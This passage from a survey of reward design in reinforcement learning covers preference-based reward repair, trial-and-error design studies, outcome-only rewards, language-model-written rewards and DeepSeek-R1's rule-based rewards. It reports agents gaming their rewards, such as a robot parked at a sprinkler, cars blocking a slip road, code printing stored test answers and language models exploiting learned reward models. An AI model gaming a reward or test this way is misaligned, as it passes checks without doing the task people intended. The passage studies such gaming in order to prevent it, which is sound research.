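They derive this as a Bayesian estimate. Before any comparisons, the true reward is most likely to equal the designed one, and other values follow a normal distribution around it with variance v. The most probable reward after the comparisons is the one that minimises

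preference loss + (r′)²/(2v).

The second term penalizes departures from the designer's guess, and a smaller v makes the penalty larger. In the boat race, suppose v is 4 and only the total score for looping can change. One comparison then lowers that score by 2, which makes the two attempts equal. Lowering it by 4 in total takes eight or nine comparisons with the same answer. The designer's guess therefore has a large influence when there is little data and less as the data grows.

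In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit. A tanh function in the network's last layer keeps the correction for each step between −1 and 1. A correction of −4 for looping would have to spread over more than four steps, which is easy in a long episode. But if the designed reward for one action exceeds the reward for another by more than 2 on a single step, no correction can reverse their order. Cao and colleagues therefore scale down designed rewards that vary too much.

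Cao and colleagues found that learning a separate correction to the first reward worked better than the seemingly simpler method of training one network to imitate that reward and then continuing to train it on comparisons. They tested both methods on a robot arm that has to press a button, starting from a reward learned from demonstrations. The arm's success rate stalled at 20% with the single network and reached 100% with the separate correction. When training switched from the imitation loss to the comparison loss, the gradients in the single network fell almost to zero, so the reward model stopped learning.

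### How well the correction works on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, using ten runs on each of eight simulated tasks. Four tasks used a robot arm, two repeated arm tasks with camera images as input, and two required a robot to learn to walk. A program supplied the preferences by comparing short clips according to a true reward hidden from the agent. The first guess at the reward came from a person, the language model GPT-5, or demonstrations. A typical hand-written guess for the arm was the negative sum of the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its destination. All three kinds of guess led to faster learning than PEBBLE.

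The corrections supplied the part of the goal that the designed rewards were missing. Agents trained only on a designed reward succeeded at most 60% of the time at pressing a button and unlocking a door, while agents trained on the corrected rewards reached 100%. With camera images, the designed rewards couldn't refer to the object's current position, and agents trained on them alone almost never succeeded.

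GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker was a plausible guess that went wrong. It included terms for forward speed, an upright torso and height, which all matter, but it added them together, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by speed. A walker could collect half the maximum reward by standing still at the right height. The correction had to cancel part of this reward before it could help, and the agent learned more slowly than it did with a simple hand-written penalty for leaning.

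Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a designed reward, so that it rewarded the robot for moving away from the object. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with a correction term still reached 100% success at pressing the button. The network receives the designed reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values go with better behaviour and reverse the scale, much as the negative weights did in Hu and colleagues' cart-pole tests. On the door-unlocking task, however, the agent with the correction term learned more slowly than PEBBLE did without any designed reward.

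People also make mistakes in their comparisons. The table gives final success rates on the button task under two kinds of simulated error. Noisy judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they err mostly on close calls. Mistaken judges reverse a fixed share of their answers, however obvious the right answer is.

| First guess at the reward | Noisy judges | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
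| None (reward learned from comparisons only) | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The designed reward helped most where the comparisons were worst, which fits the Bayesian account, in which it still pulls the estimate towards something sensible when the data conflict. But raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 15% halved the success rate with a hand-written reward. The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because Cao and colleagues used a different base method and shorter training for it.

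The method also needed fewer comparisons. The button task usually used 5,000, which would take a person about 14 hours at ten seconds each. When the researchers asked for 5 comparisons at a time instead of 50, or asked a quarter as often, PEBBLE's success rate dropped below 60%. The method stayed at 85% or higher when it corrected a hand-written or GPT-5 reward.

Only one experiment used real people. Five volunteers made a total of 400 comparisons for a task in which a robot arm opens a window, and the agent with a designed reward again learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward to help with doubtful cases, which wouldn't be possible in a task without a known reward. Cao and colleagues report that in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy. So the volunteers didn't simply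 follow the totals, but the experiment can't show how they would have judged without them.

Finally, Cao and colleagues tested policies from simulation on a physical robot arm, with 100 attempts per result. After 800,000 training steps, policies trained with the corrected reward pushed a cube successfully in 95% of attempts, compared with 90% for PEBBLE. They picked up the cube and carried it to a goal in 95% of attempts, compared with 0% for PEBBLE. The results show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real arm, but they don't show how well the method works with human judgement, because the preferences came from the simulator's true reward.

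### Repairing a reward that the agent exploits

The hand-written rewards in those tasks at least drew the robot towards the object. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead study rewards that lead a trained agent to behave badly. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also adds a learned correction g to the designed reward, but uses a different loss and different comparisons.

In the boat race, subtracting 4 from the reward for looping predicts the person's choice as well as adding 4 to the reward for finishing. The two corrections lead to different behaviour if there is a third option. Suppose the designed reward gives 11 to a shortcut that nobody has compared yet and that is actually the best route. If looping drops to 8, the shortcut has the highest score, so the agent tries it next. If finishing rises to 14 instead, the agent takes the ordinary route and never discovers the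 shortcut.

PBRR prefers the first kind of correction. Its loss has three terms:

1. The usual preference loss for the corrected reward.
2. A penalty on g² for both attempts in a pair that the designed reward already ranked correctly. This leaves the reward alone where it seems to work.
3. A penalty on g² for the preferred attempt in a pair that the designed reward ranked wrongly. The cheapest repair is then to lower the score of the worse attempt.

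In the boat race, adding 4 to finishing would incur a penalty proportional to 16, and subtracting 4 from looping would incur none. This asymmetry suits designed rewards that are too high somewhere, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. Designers often underestimate how small rewards add up, or overlook a bug that an agent can exploit. The weight on both penalties shrinks as the number of pairs that the designed reward ranked correctly grows, so the data can eventually outweigh the assumption.

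To collect comparisons, the program trains a policy on the current reward, gathers attempts from that policy and from a reference policy, and asks a judge to compare each attempt from one with each attempt from the other. It then refits the correction and repeats. The reference policy can perform poorly, but it has to behave differently from the trained policy so that the judge can see what is wrong.

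PBRR lowers scores that are too high, so it can still miss the best behaviour if the designer undervalued it. Suppose the boat's shortcut is only slightly better than the ordinary route, and a fourth route, with a designed score of 9, is better than all the others. After the repair, the agent takes the shortcut, and the judge prefers it to the reference attempt. The reward already ranks the two this way, so it doesn't change, and the agent never tries the fourth route.

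### What the theorems assume

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for a version of PBRR with an extra safeguard, the total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The safeguard applies when a comparison with the reference policy would provide too little information. The program then compares the two policies that the data so far distinguish least well. An earlier method that learns the reward from scratch has the same guarantee, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features with bounded size, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. One version of the result also assumes that the environment's dynamics are known, and another covers small environments where they aren't. With neural networks and complex tasks, the safeguard takes too much computation, so the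 researchers left it out of their main experiments.

The second result covers PBRR without the safeguard. If the best policy for the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective. Because the policy is optimal for the repaired reward, none of its attempts ranks below any reference attempt under that reward. The judge has compared all of these pairs, and the repaired reward matches every judgment, so the judge didn't rank any of the policy's attempts below a reference attempt either.

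The theorem assumes that the judges never err and that they rank attempts by how far their actions fall short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that the judges compare every pair of attempts the two policies could produce, that the correction fits all their answers, and that the two penalties shrink to zero. In the experiments, the simulated judges made random errors, and they ranked attempts by total reward because the theoretical measure was too hard to compute. The theorem therefore explains why the method should work but doesn't apply exactly to the experiments. It also guarantees little when the reference policy is bad, since doing at least as well as a bad policy is easy.

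### Four tasks with rewards that invite hacking

The tests used four simulated tasks from earlier research on reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the designed reward | What an agent learns from it | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | Imitates real governments' strategies |
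| Dosing insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Steering self-driving cars near a motorway entrance | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that others can't join | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

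Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. All the judges were simulated because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, so many answers from human experts would have cost too much.

With three runs per method, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks and eventually outperformed the reference policy. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, the method of Cao and colleagues, and training on the designed reward while staying close to the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, PBRR was clearly better in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. Three runs are few for methods that vary so much, so the researchers later added six more, though with fewer rounds in every task but the tomato grid. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative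 in at least one round in every task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR in any task once the comparisons had begun.

Further tests changed one factor at a time. An untrained, random reference policy worked about as well as the original ones, so the contrast it provided mattered more than its skill. PBRR also worked when the designed reward was too low in places, although it then needed more comparisons on the tomato grid. Slightly noisier judges made no difference on that grid, but doubling the noise lowered performance. With doubled noise, judges get a pair right 75% of the time if they would otherwise get it right 90% of the time.

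### Why the two sets of results differ

Cao and colleagues found that a correction term could fix even a reversed reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the same method, it often fell short, and it did badly on the tomato grid even after many comparisons. These results are compatible because a correction can only repair errors that show up in the comparisons.

On the tomato grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the agent first learned to head for the sprinkler. Their version of Cao and colleagues' method then compared pairs of the agent's own attempts, choosing those for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. All of these attempts went to the sprinkler, and some watered a few tomatoes on the way. The judge preferred those, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid. The agent kept going there and never explored the tomatoes in the other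 half.

Such comparisons can't expose the flaw because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two attempts' total rewards. If both attempts spend the same time at the sprinkler, its reward cancels out, and no answer from the judge can lower it. If one attempt avoids the sprinkler, the reward doesn't cancel, and the judge's answer can lower it. The reversed reward on the button task was much easier to find because it was wrong in the same way everywhere, so almost any two attempts at different distances from the button would reveal it.

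The timing of the comparisons may matter too. Cao and colleagues collected comparisons every few thousand steps, from stored clips that included the agent's clumsy early attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy on the current reward before each round of questions, so the agent had already learned to exploit the flaw by the first round. Cao and colleagues' procedure gives a judge more varied behavior to compare. The two papers also used different training algorithms, and Cao and colleagues' judges compared 50-step clips, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' judges mostly compared whole episodes. No experiment has separated these effects.

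The new loss alone doesn't explain the difference. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it in the other correction methods, those methods still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every task except traffic. When they kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used the ordinary loss, performance became less stable. On the tomato grid, the correction then raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy instead of looking for the remaining tomatoes.

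The papers also seem to disagree about uninformative rewards. Cao and colleagues report that their method worked well with random values as the designed reward, but PBRR failed on the tomato grid when the designed reward was an untrained neural network. Random values may largely average out over a clip, whereas an untrained network consistently gives particular states higher rewards for no reason, and PBRR's penalties preserve those differences wherever they happen to match a judge's answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that learning the reward from scratch is probably better without an informative first guess.

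Even a successful repair may hold only for the amount of training that produced it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than the repair itself had taken. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, the patient's health eventually got worse while the agent was still optimising the repaired reward, probably because longer training led it to behaviour that no judge had compared. The researchers recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used. A designer who wants to train for longer would need fresh comparisons along the way and a check on the patient's health that doesn't depend on the repaired reward.

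## The view that only the outcome should be rewarded

Restricting, weighting and repairing a designed reward all take work, and each can fail. A simpler response is to train on the task reward alone. A delivery robot would then get a reward when the parcel arrives and nothing for approaching the door.

Two standard textbooks tell designers to measure what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should behave, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Knox and colleagues explain why a hint about how to behave is riskier than a second goal. If people want a car to save fuel and avoid collisions, a car that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash is doing what they want, provided that the designer has weighted the two goals correctly. A penalty for changing lanes, which one published driving reward includes, is only a hint about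 how to drive well. It discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The car can therefore score better on this term while driving worse, and every hint a designer adds is another term that an agent can exploit in this way.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward. Just over half were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

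The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent became thirsty with probability 0.1. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it was hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step. The aim was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A reward counted as correct if its best policy did as well at the task as the best policy for the plain task reward, wherever the food and water were.

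When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' rewards described the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

One participant chose a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These rewards rank the four states from best to worst, but the agent maximises the total over time. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps and a little under 0.2 per step on average. If the food is nine steps away, an average trip consists of about 6.1 steps walking until the agent reaches the food or gets thirsty and turns back, 3.9 steps eating, and 6.1 steps walking back thirsty. The trip earns roughly 0.3 × 6.1 + 3.9 − 6.1, or about −0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. If the food is three steps away, a trip takes about 13 steps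 and earns about 5.4, so it is well worth making.

Most participants (83%) talked about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the incorrect rewards.

Almost all participants (97%) added guidance, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward. They had a reason to add it, because a $10 bonus for the ten participants whose agents had the highest cumulative task scores favoured fast learning.

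Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well with one algorithm or setting often works badly with another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by task score. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). They also compared 107 of the participants' rewards across four learning algorithms and found that the rankings were mostly unrelated. The plain task reward ranked first with both of the algorithms whose rankings agreed most.

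Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Their definition is broad, because a participant's submitted reward could be the best one for their own algorithm and still count as overfitted.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

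Knox and colleagues examined 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They were confident that 13 of the rewards included shaping, such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or for overtaking. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers, and had enough information on nine to compare whole drives. Seven of those nine rewards gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

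Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when one trip in ten ends in a crash, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. If a full trip is 10 km, that is one crash every 95 km, because the failed trip ends after 5 km. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards they examined, driving remains the better choice until the car crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world safety is not a fair standard for it.

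This is strong evidence that designers make mistakes, but weaker evidence that they should leave out guidance. A collision is an outcome, so the designer has to decide how bad it is even after deleting every bonus for lane position. Someone might defend a small collision penalty by arguing that a large one teaches an agent early in training not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the task reward but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the full value as the driving improves, which is a temporary form of shaping.

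### Better design instead of no design

Neither group of researchers concludes that designers should stop giving guidance. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the task reward and the shaping reward separately, reporting the agent's score on both, and using shaping methods with a proven guarantee. They also offer eight checks. One is to take two drives, one of which people clearly prefer, and see whether that drive gets the higher reward. Another is to look for outcomes that the reward leaves out.

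Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. They also want more tools for designers, such as He and Dragan's program that proposes test environments. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. This measure can mislead a designer if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

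In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto also allow for human knowledge, and suggest putting it in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved that, for an agent that stores its values in a table, initial values have the same effect as potential-based shaping. Anyone who accepts Sutton and Barto's advice therefore has little reason to object to such shaping. The main disagreement is over hints that can change which policy is best.

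### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward program from a task description, but its programs have similar faults. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on grid tasks, with ten training runs per condition. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates at the end of training.

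| Task | Task reward only | Written once by the model | Revised after short trials | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom, six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

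The model's first attempt made the agent perform worse where it could already succeed fairly often. Guidance made a large difference in the bigger DoorKey grid and in KeyCorridor, where success was rare.

One program the model wrote for the larger DoorKey grid gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this bonus and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other programs used the wrong numbers for actions or relied on information the environment didn't provide. To separate the effect of the program from luck in training, the researchers trained agents on all 25 combinations of five programs and five random seeds. They estimated that the program accounted for 96% of the variation in success in the larger DoorKey grid.

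To revise the rewards, the researchers trained an agent briefly, measured its success rate and average reward, and sent these figures back to the language model with a diagnosis. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning of reward hacking. The diagnosis seems to matter less than giving the model a general list of common mistakes. In KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5% when the model got only the figures, 70.7% when it also got the list, and 86.7% when it got the diagnosis as well. When the model got a full description of the environment and the list of mistakes from the start, revision gave no statistically clear advantage in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

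The warning also appeared when nothing was wrong. Simulated running has no success signal, so the measured success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every round. The language model responded by removing helpful parts of the reward. This kind of check therefore needs a task reward to compare with the designed reward.

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose testing several candidate rewards during training. At chosen points, their program copies the current agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate, and scores them all on the same measure of success. Early in training, the rankings were unreliable because a weak agent hasn't yet reached the situations where the rewards differ. The program therefore waits until one candidate wins clearly and repeatedly.

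Wu and colleagues' main test, in which a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet, counts against rewarding the outcome from the start. Over eight runs, agents trained directly on a reward faithful to the task had an average final success rate of 2.2%. The average was 16.3% when agents had a short warm-up on a reward with more guidance and then switched to the faithful one for the rest of training, and 8.9% when the warm-up was twice as long. Results varied a lot between runs, and they found no warm-up length that suited every set of candidates.

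### A cost of one for every step

Experiments with robots that have to reach a goal provide better evidence for rewarding only the outcome. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a robot a reward of −1 on every step until it reached its goal. The total reward is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the one that reaches the goal fastest. The designer has to recognise success without necessarily knowing how to achieve it.

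They compared three rewards for a simulated arm with two joints that has to move its fingertip to a target:

- a guiding reward, which was minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it
- a contact reward, which was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere
- the step cost of −1

Over 30 runs with each reward, agents learned fastest from the guiding reward and slowest from the step penalty. By the end of training, though, agents trained on the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast as those trained on the guiding reward in the easier version of the task, and twice as fast in the harder one. When Vasan and colleagues scored both groups by the guiding reward, the step-penalty agents still matched the others in the easier version and beat them in the harder one.

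The comparison changes when episodes end as well as the reward. With the step cost, an episode ended only when the fingertip had almost stopped on the target, while episodes with the other two rewards always ran for 1,000 steps. Some of the advantage may come from this stopping rule, which also gives the agent some information about what the designer wants.

A step cost is also safe only if reaching the goal is the one way to end an episode. If the corridor had a pit one step from the start, the agent would lose 1 by falling in and 3 by walking to the goal, so the best policy would be to fall in. Ending the episode when time runs out can create the same problem. Vasan and colleagues avoided it by moving the arm to a new starting position when time ran out, keeping the same goal and the same episode, and giving the agent an extra penalty for the reset.

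The agent still has to find the goal by accident at first. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps, and found that this count predicted how well training would go. They judged about ten hits to be enough. The count depended on the time limit for each attempt. One real robot arm averaged 13.0 hits with six-second attempts and 7.8 with thirty-second attempts, probably because longer attempts leave the arm stuck in unhelpful positions for longer. A designer can shorten the attempts without changing the task, and so use the training set-up to supply some of the knowledge that would otherwise go into a shaping reward.

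With suitable time limits, four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled robots, learned their tasks from scratch using camera images, in 60,000 to 160,000 steps. On the two arms, policies trained with a penalty for each step were slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward and stayed on the target longer. All these tasks involve moving towards something visible, which a robot can manage by chance, but random movements are far less likely to assemble a piece of furniture.

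### What DeepSeek-R1 rewarded

Language models give the outcome-only approach a much better starting point, because they have already learned from large amounts of human writing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the agent's actions are the pieces of text it adds, and the reward usually arrives only when the text is complete.

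*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek-AI trained to reason. The company trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned only to predict text. It skipped the usual training on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. To assign rewards, a program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its code for programming problems on test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

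DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored the final answer or individual steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking during large-scale training. The models would also have needed retraining, which takes computing power and complicates the process.

Even so, the reward for R1-Zero had a designed part, a format reward for putting the reasoning between two markers, which was added to the accuracy reward with equal weight. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the results, reports that models trained on accuracy alone can learn the format quickly if the prompt is well designed, and that format rewards may encourage reward hacking. Training also included a small penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which DeepSeek-AI replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

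R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so 900 out of 1,000 words earned 0.9. This slightly reduced performance, but the company kept it because people prefer readable text. The language reward is a plain bonus with no guarantee of policy invariance. It is meant to change what the model learns, since people want readable reasoning for its own sake and the accuracy reward did not cover it. DeepSeek-R1's training also included example solutions and, in a late stage, reward models for general requests.

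### When the outcome gives too little to learn from

DeepSeek-AI's method shows exactly how outcome-only training depends on occasional success. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the program turns each answer's reward into a training signal:

signal = (reward − average reward of the 16)/(standard deviation of the 16).

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the accuracy rewards have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Based on these rewards alone, each correct answer gets a signal of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question.

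A model that answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it is correct once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%. DeepSeek-AI notes that its starting model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions. The human knowledge was in the initial policy, as the textbook advice recommends.

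An agent without such preparation may never start learning. In the larger DoorKey grid, training with 50% more episodes raised the success rate of an agent given only the task reward to just 4.7%. More training would eventually help if the agent succeeds occasionally, but it may be impractical, especially on a real robot.

Many outcomes are also hard to check. DeepSeek-AI says that a dependable reward for writing is difficult to build, and that a model is more likely to find shortcuts when another model assigns the reward. A program can record whether a car arrived, but not whether it balanced speed, comfort and safety well.

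An agent can also exploit an outcome check. For one of their robot arms, Vasan and colleagues defined success as a bean bag covering more than 12% of the arm's camera image, a proxy for the arm having moved close to it. In a programming test, code that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers passes every case without solving the problem, and a correct final answer in mathematics earns full reward even if the reasoning is wrong. Removing the designed hints leaves fewer terms to exploit, but training then optimises only for passing the outcome check.

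## Does preserving the best policy help in practice?

Adding a potential-based shaping reward to the outcome reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but designers seldom obtain that policy. They stop training when time or money runs out and use whatever policy the agent has reached, and the invariance theorem does not limit how far that policy is from the best one. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore argue that designers should seek improvement instead of invariance, meaning a policy that does better on the task than the one they would otherwise have had. A defender of invariance can reply that improvement at one stopping point does not prevent the designed reward from misleading the agent later.

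### When shaping speeds up learning

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) uses the reward horizon to explain why shaping helps. The horizon is roughly the number of decisions an agent has to try in a row before it can tell from the rewards which first action is best. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the task reward alone has a horizon of 3 from cell 0, because no shorter sequence of moves reaches the goal. The potentials 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 cut the horizon to 1, because stepping right now earns more than stepping left in every cell.

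Their learning algorithm tries every plan of that length from each state that the best policy visits. With two actions and no chance events, a horizon of 1 gives 2 plans, a horizon of 3 gives 8, and a horizon of 20 gives over a million. They prove that learning time can grow exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states.

A shaping reward can preserve the best policy but force an agent to plan further ahead to find it. Suppose cell 0 has a potential of 10 and every other cell has 0. An agent that is back in cell 0 after n steps still holds potential worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Until n reaches 24, this is more than the 0.81 it would get for reaching the goal. An agent that only compares plans shorter than 24 moves therefore can't tell that it should start by going right, and there are about 17 million plans of 24 moves.

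Laud and DeJong also tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker that learned by ordinary Q-learning. When they gave the shaping reward after every action, the average distance first reached 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It took 2,700 episodes when they gave the average shaping reward every five actions, 4,500 when they gave it every fifteen, and 7,000 without shaping. Giving the average instead of the sum also made the total reward smaller, so delay may not explain the whole difference. Littman and co-authors (2022) similarly advise designers to choose, among rewards with the same best behaviour, one that makes good actions easy to tell from bad ones and keeps the horizon short.

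A good potential isn't enough if the learning algorithm doesn't know how good it is. Even with the optimal values as the potential, a standard algorithm keeps the original discount factor and still explores to find out about distant rewards, as Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) point out in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HuRL, lowers the discount factor as well. With h(s) as the designer's estimate of a state's value, the agent trains on

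r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with discount factor λγ.

At λ = 1, HuRL leaves the original task unchanged. At λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and uses h to estimate the value of everything after that. Suppose an agent with λ = 0 is in cell 0. If h holds the corridor's optimal values, going right is worth 0.81 and staying is worth 0.73, so the agent goes right. If h is 10 in cell 0 and 0 elsewhere, the same agent stays in cell 0 forever. Because HuRL can change the best policy in this way, Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training to remove the change.

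They split the final policy's shortfall into two parts. Regret comes from solving the modified problem imperfectly, and bias comes from solving a modified problem at all. A smaller λ makes regret easier to reduce, but it can increase the bias. If h is within ε of the optimal values, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, this limit is 10,000ε for λ = 0 and about 35ε for λ = 0.95. The values of a random policy can still make a good h. In a ten-state example, they worked better than the values of a short-sighted policy that earned a higher return, because they followed the same trend as the optimal values.

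Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind BARFI, show in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how a designer's estimate of state values can reduce the exploring an agent has to do. They assume the optimal value of each state is at most β times the estimate. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8 and the estimate for the left branch is 0.3. If β is 2, the left branch is worth at most 0.6, so the agent can abandon it, and every state beyond it, after a few visits. If β is 3, the limit is 0.9, so the agent has to explore the branch.

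The main term in their upper bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of states that remain, so ruling out half of a maze reduces that term by about 30%. In their simulations, shaping helped a lot in a maze with a long useless branch and much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Their algorithm uses the estimate to cap the learned values and to scale a bonus for rarely tried actions, rather than adding it to the reward as a potential. The agent still approaches the best policy in the long run. Shaping can therefore speed up learning while keeping a guarantee about the best policy, but the speedup comes from information that the algorithm is designed to use.

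### Requiring improvement instead of invariance

Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, uses a designed reward without converting it into a potential. Let J(π) be a policy's expected task return and H(π) its expected return on the designed reward. HEPO trains two policies at once. One, π_H, sees only the designed reward. The other, π, has to

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

To enforce the constraint, HEPO trains π on the reward (1 + α)r + h, where r is the task reward, h is the designed reward, and α is a multiplier that starts at zero and can't become negative. In its simplest form, the update is

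new α = old α − η × (J(π) − J(π_H)),

with a step size η of 0.01. If π is 0.2 behind π_H on the task, α rises by 0.002. After 100 such updates, π trains on 1.2r + h. Once π moves ahead, α falls and the designed reward regains influence. Like bilevel weighting, this uses the task reward to set the balance, but HEPO needs only one number and doesn't have to work out how a change in the reward would alter the policy.

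Each policy collects half of the data, and both train on all of it with a correction for how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. HEPO uses the same data to estimate the gap in task return between the two policies. Single estimates vary widely, so it uses the median of the last eight.

The constraint comes from an earlier method, EIPO, which Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* to stop exploration bonuses from distracting agents in games where the task reward was easy to find. They require π to do as well on the task as the best policy for the task reward, which they approximate by training a second policy on that reward alone. On 61 Atari games, an agent with a plain exploration bonus had a 49% chance of beating an agent trained only on the task reward, so the bonus made no consistent difference. An agent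 trained with EIPO had a 65% chance. EIPO also beat a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. The multiplier rose during training in most games, but in some it fell because the agent needed more exploration later. EIPO's gains were less consistent with a second kind of exploration bonus.

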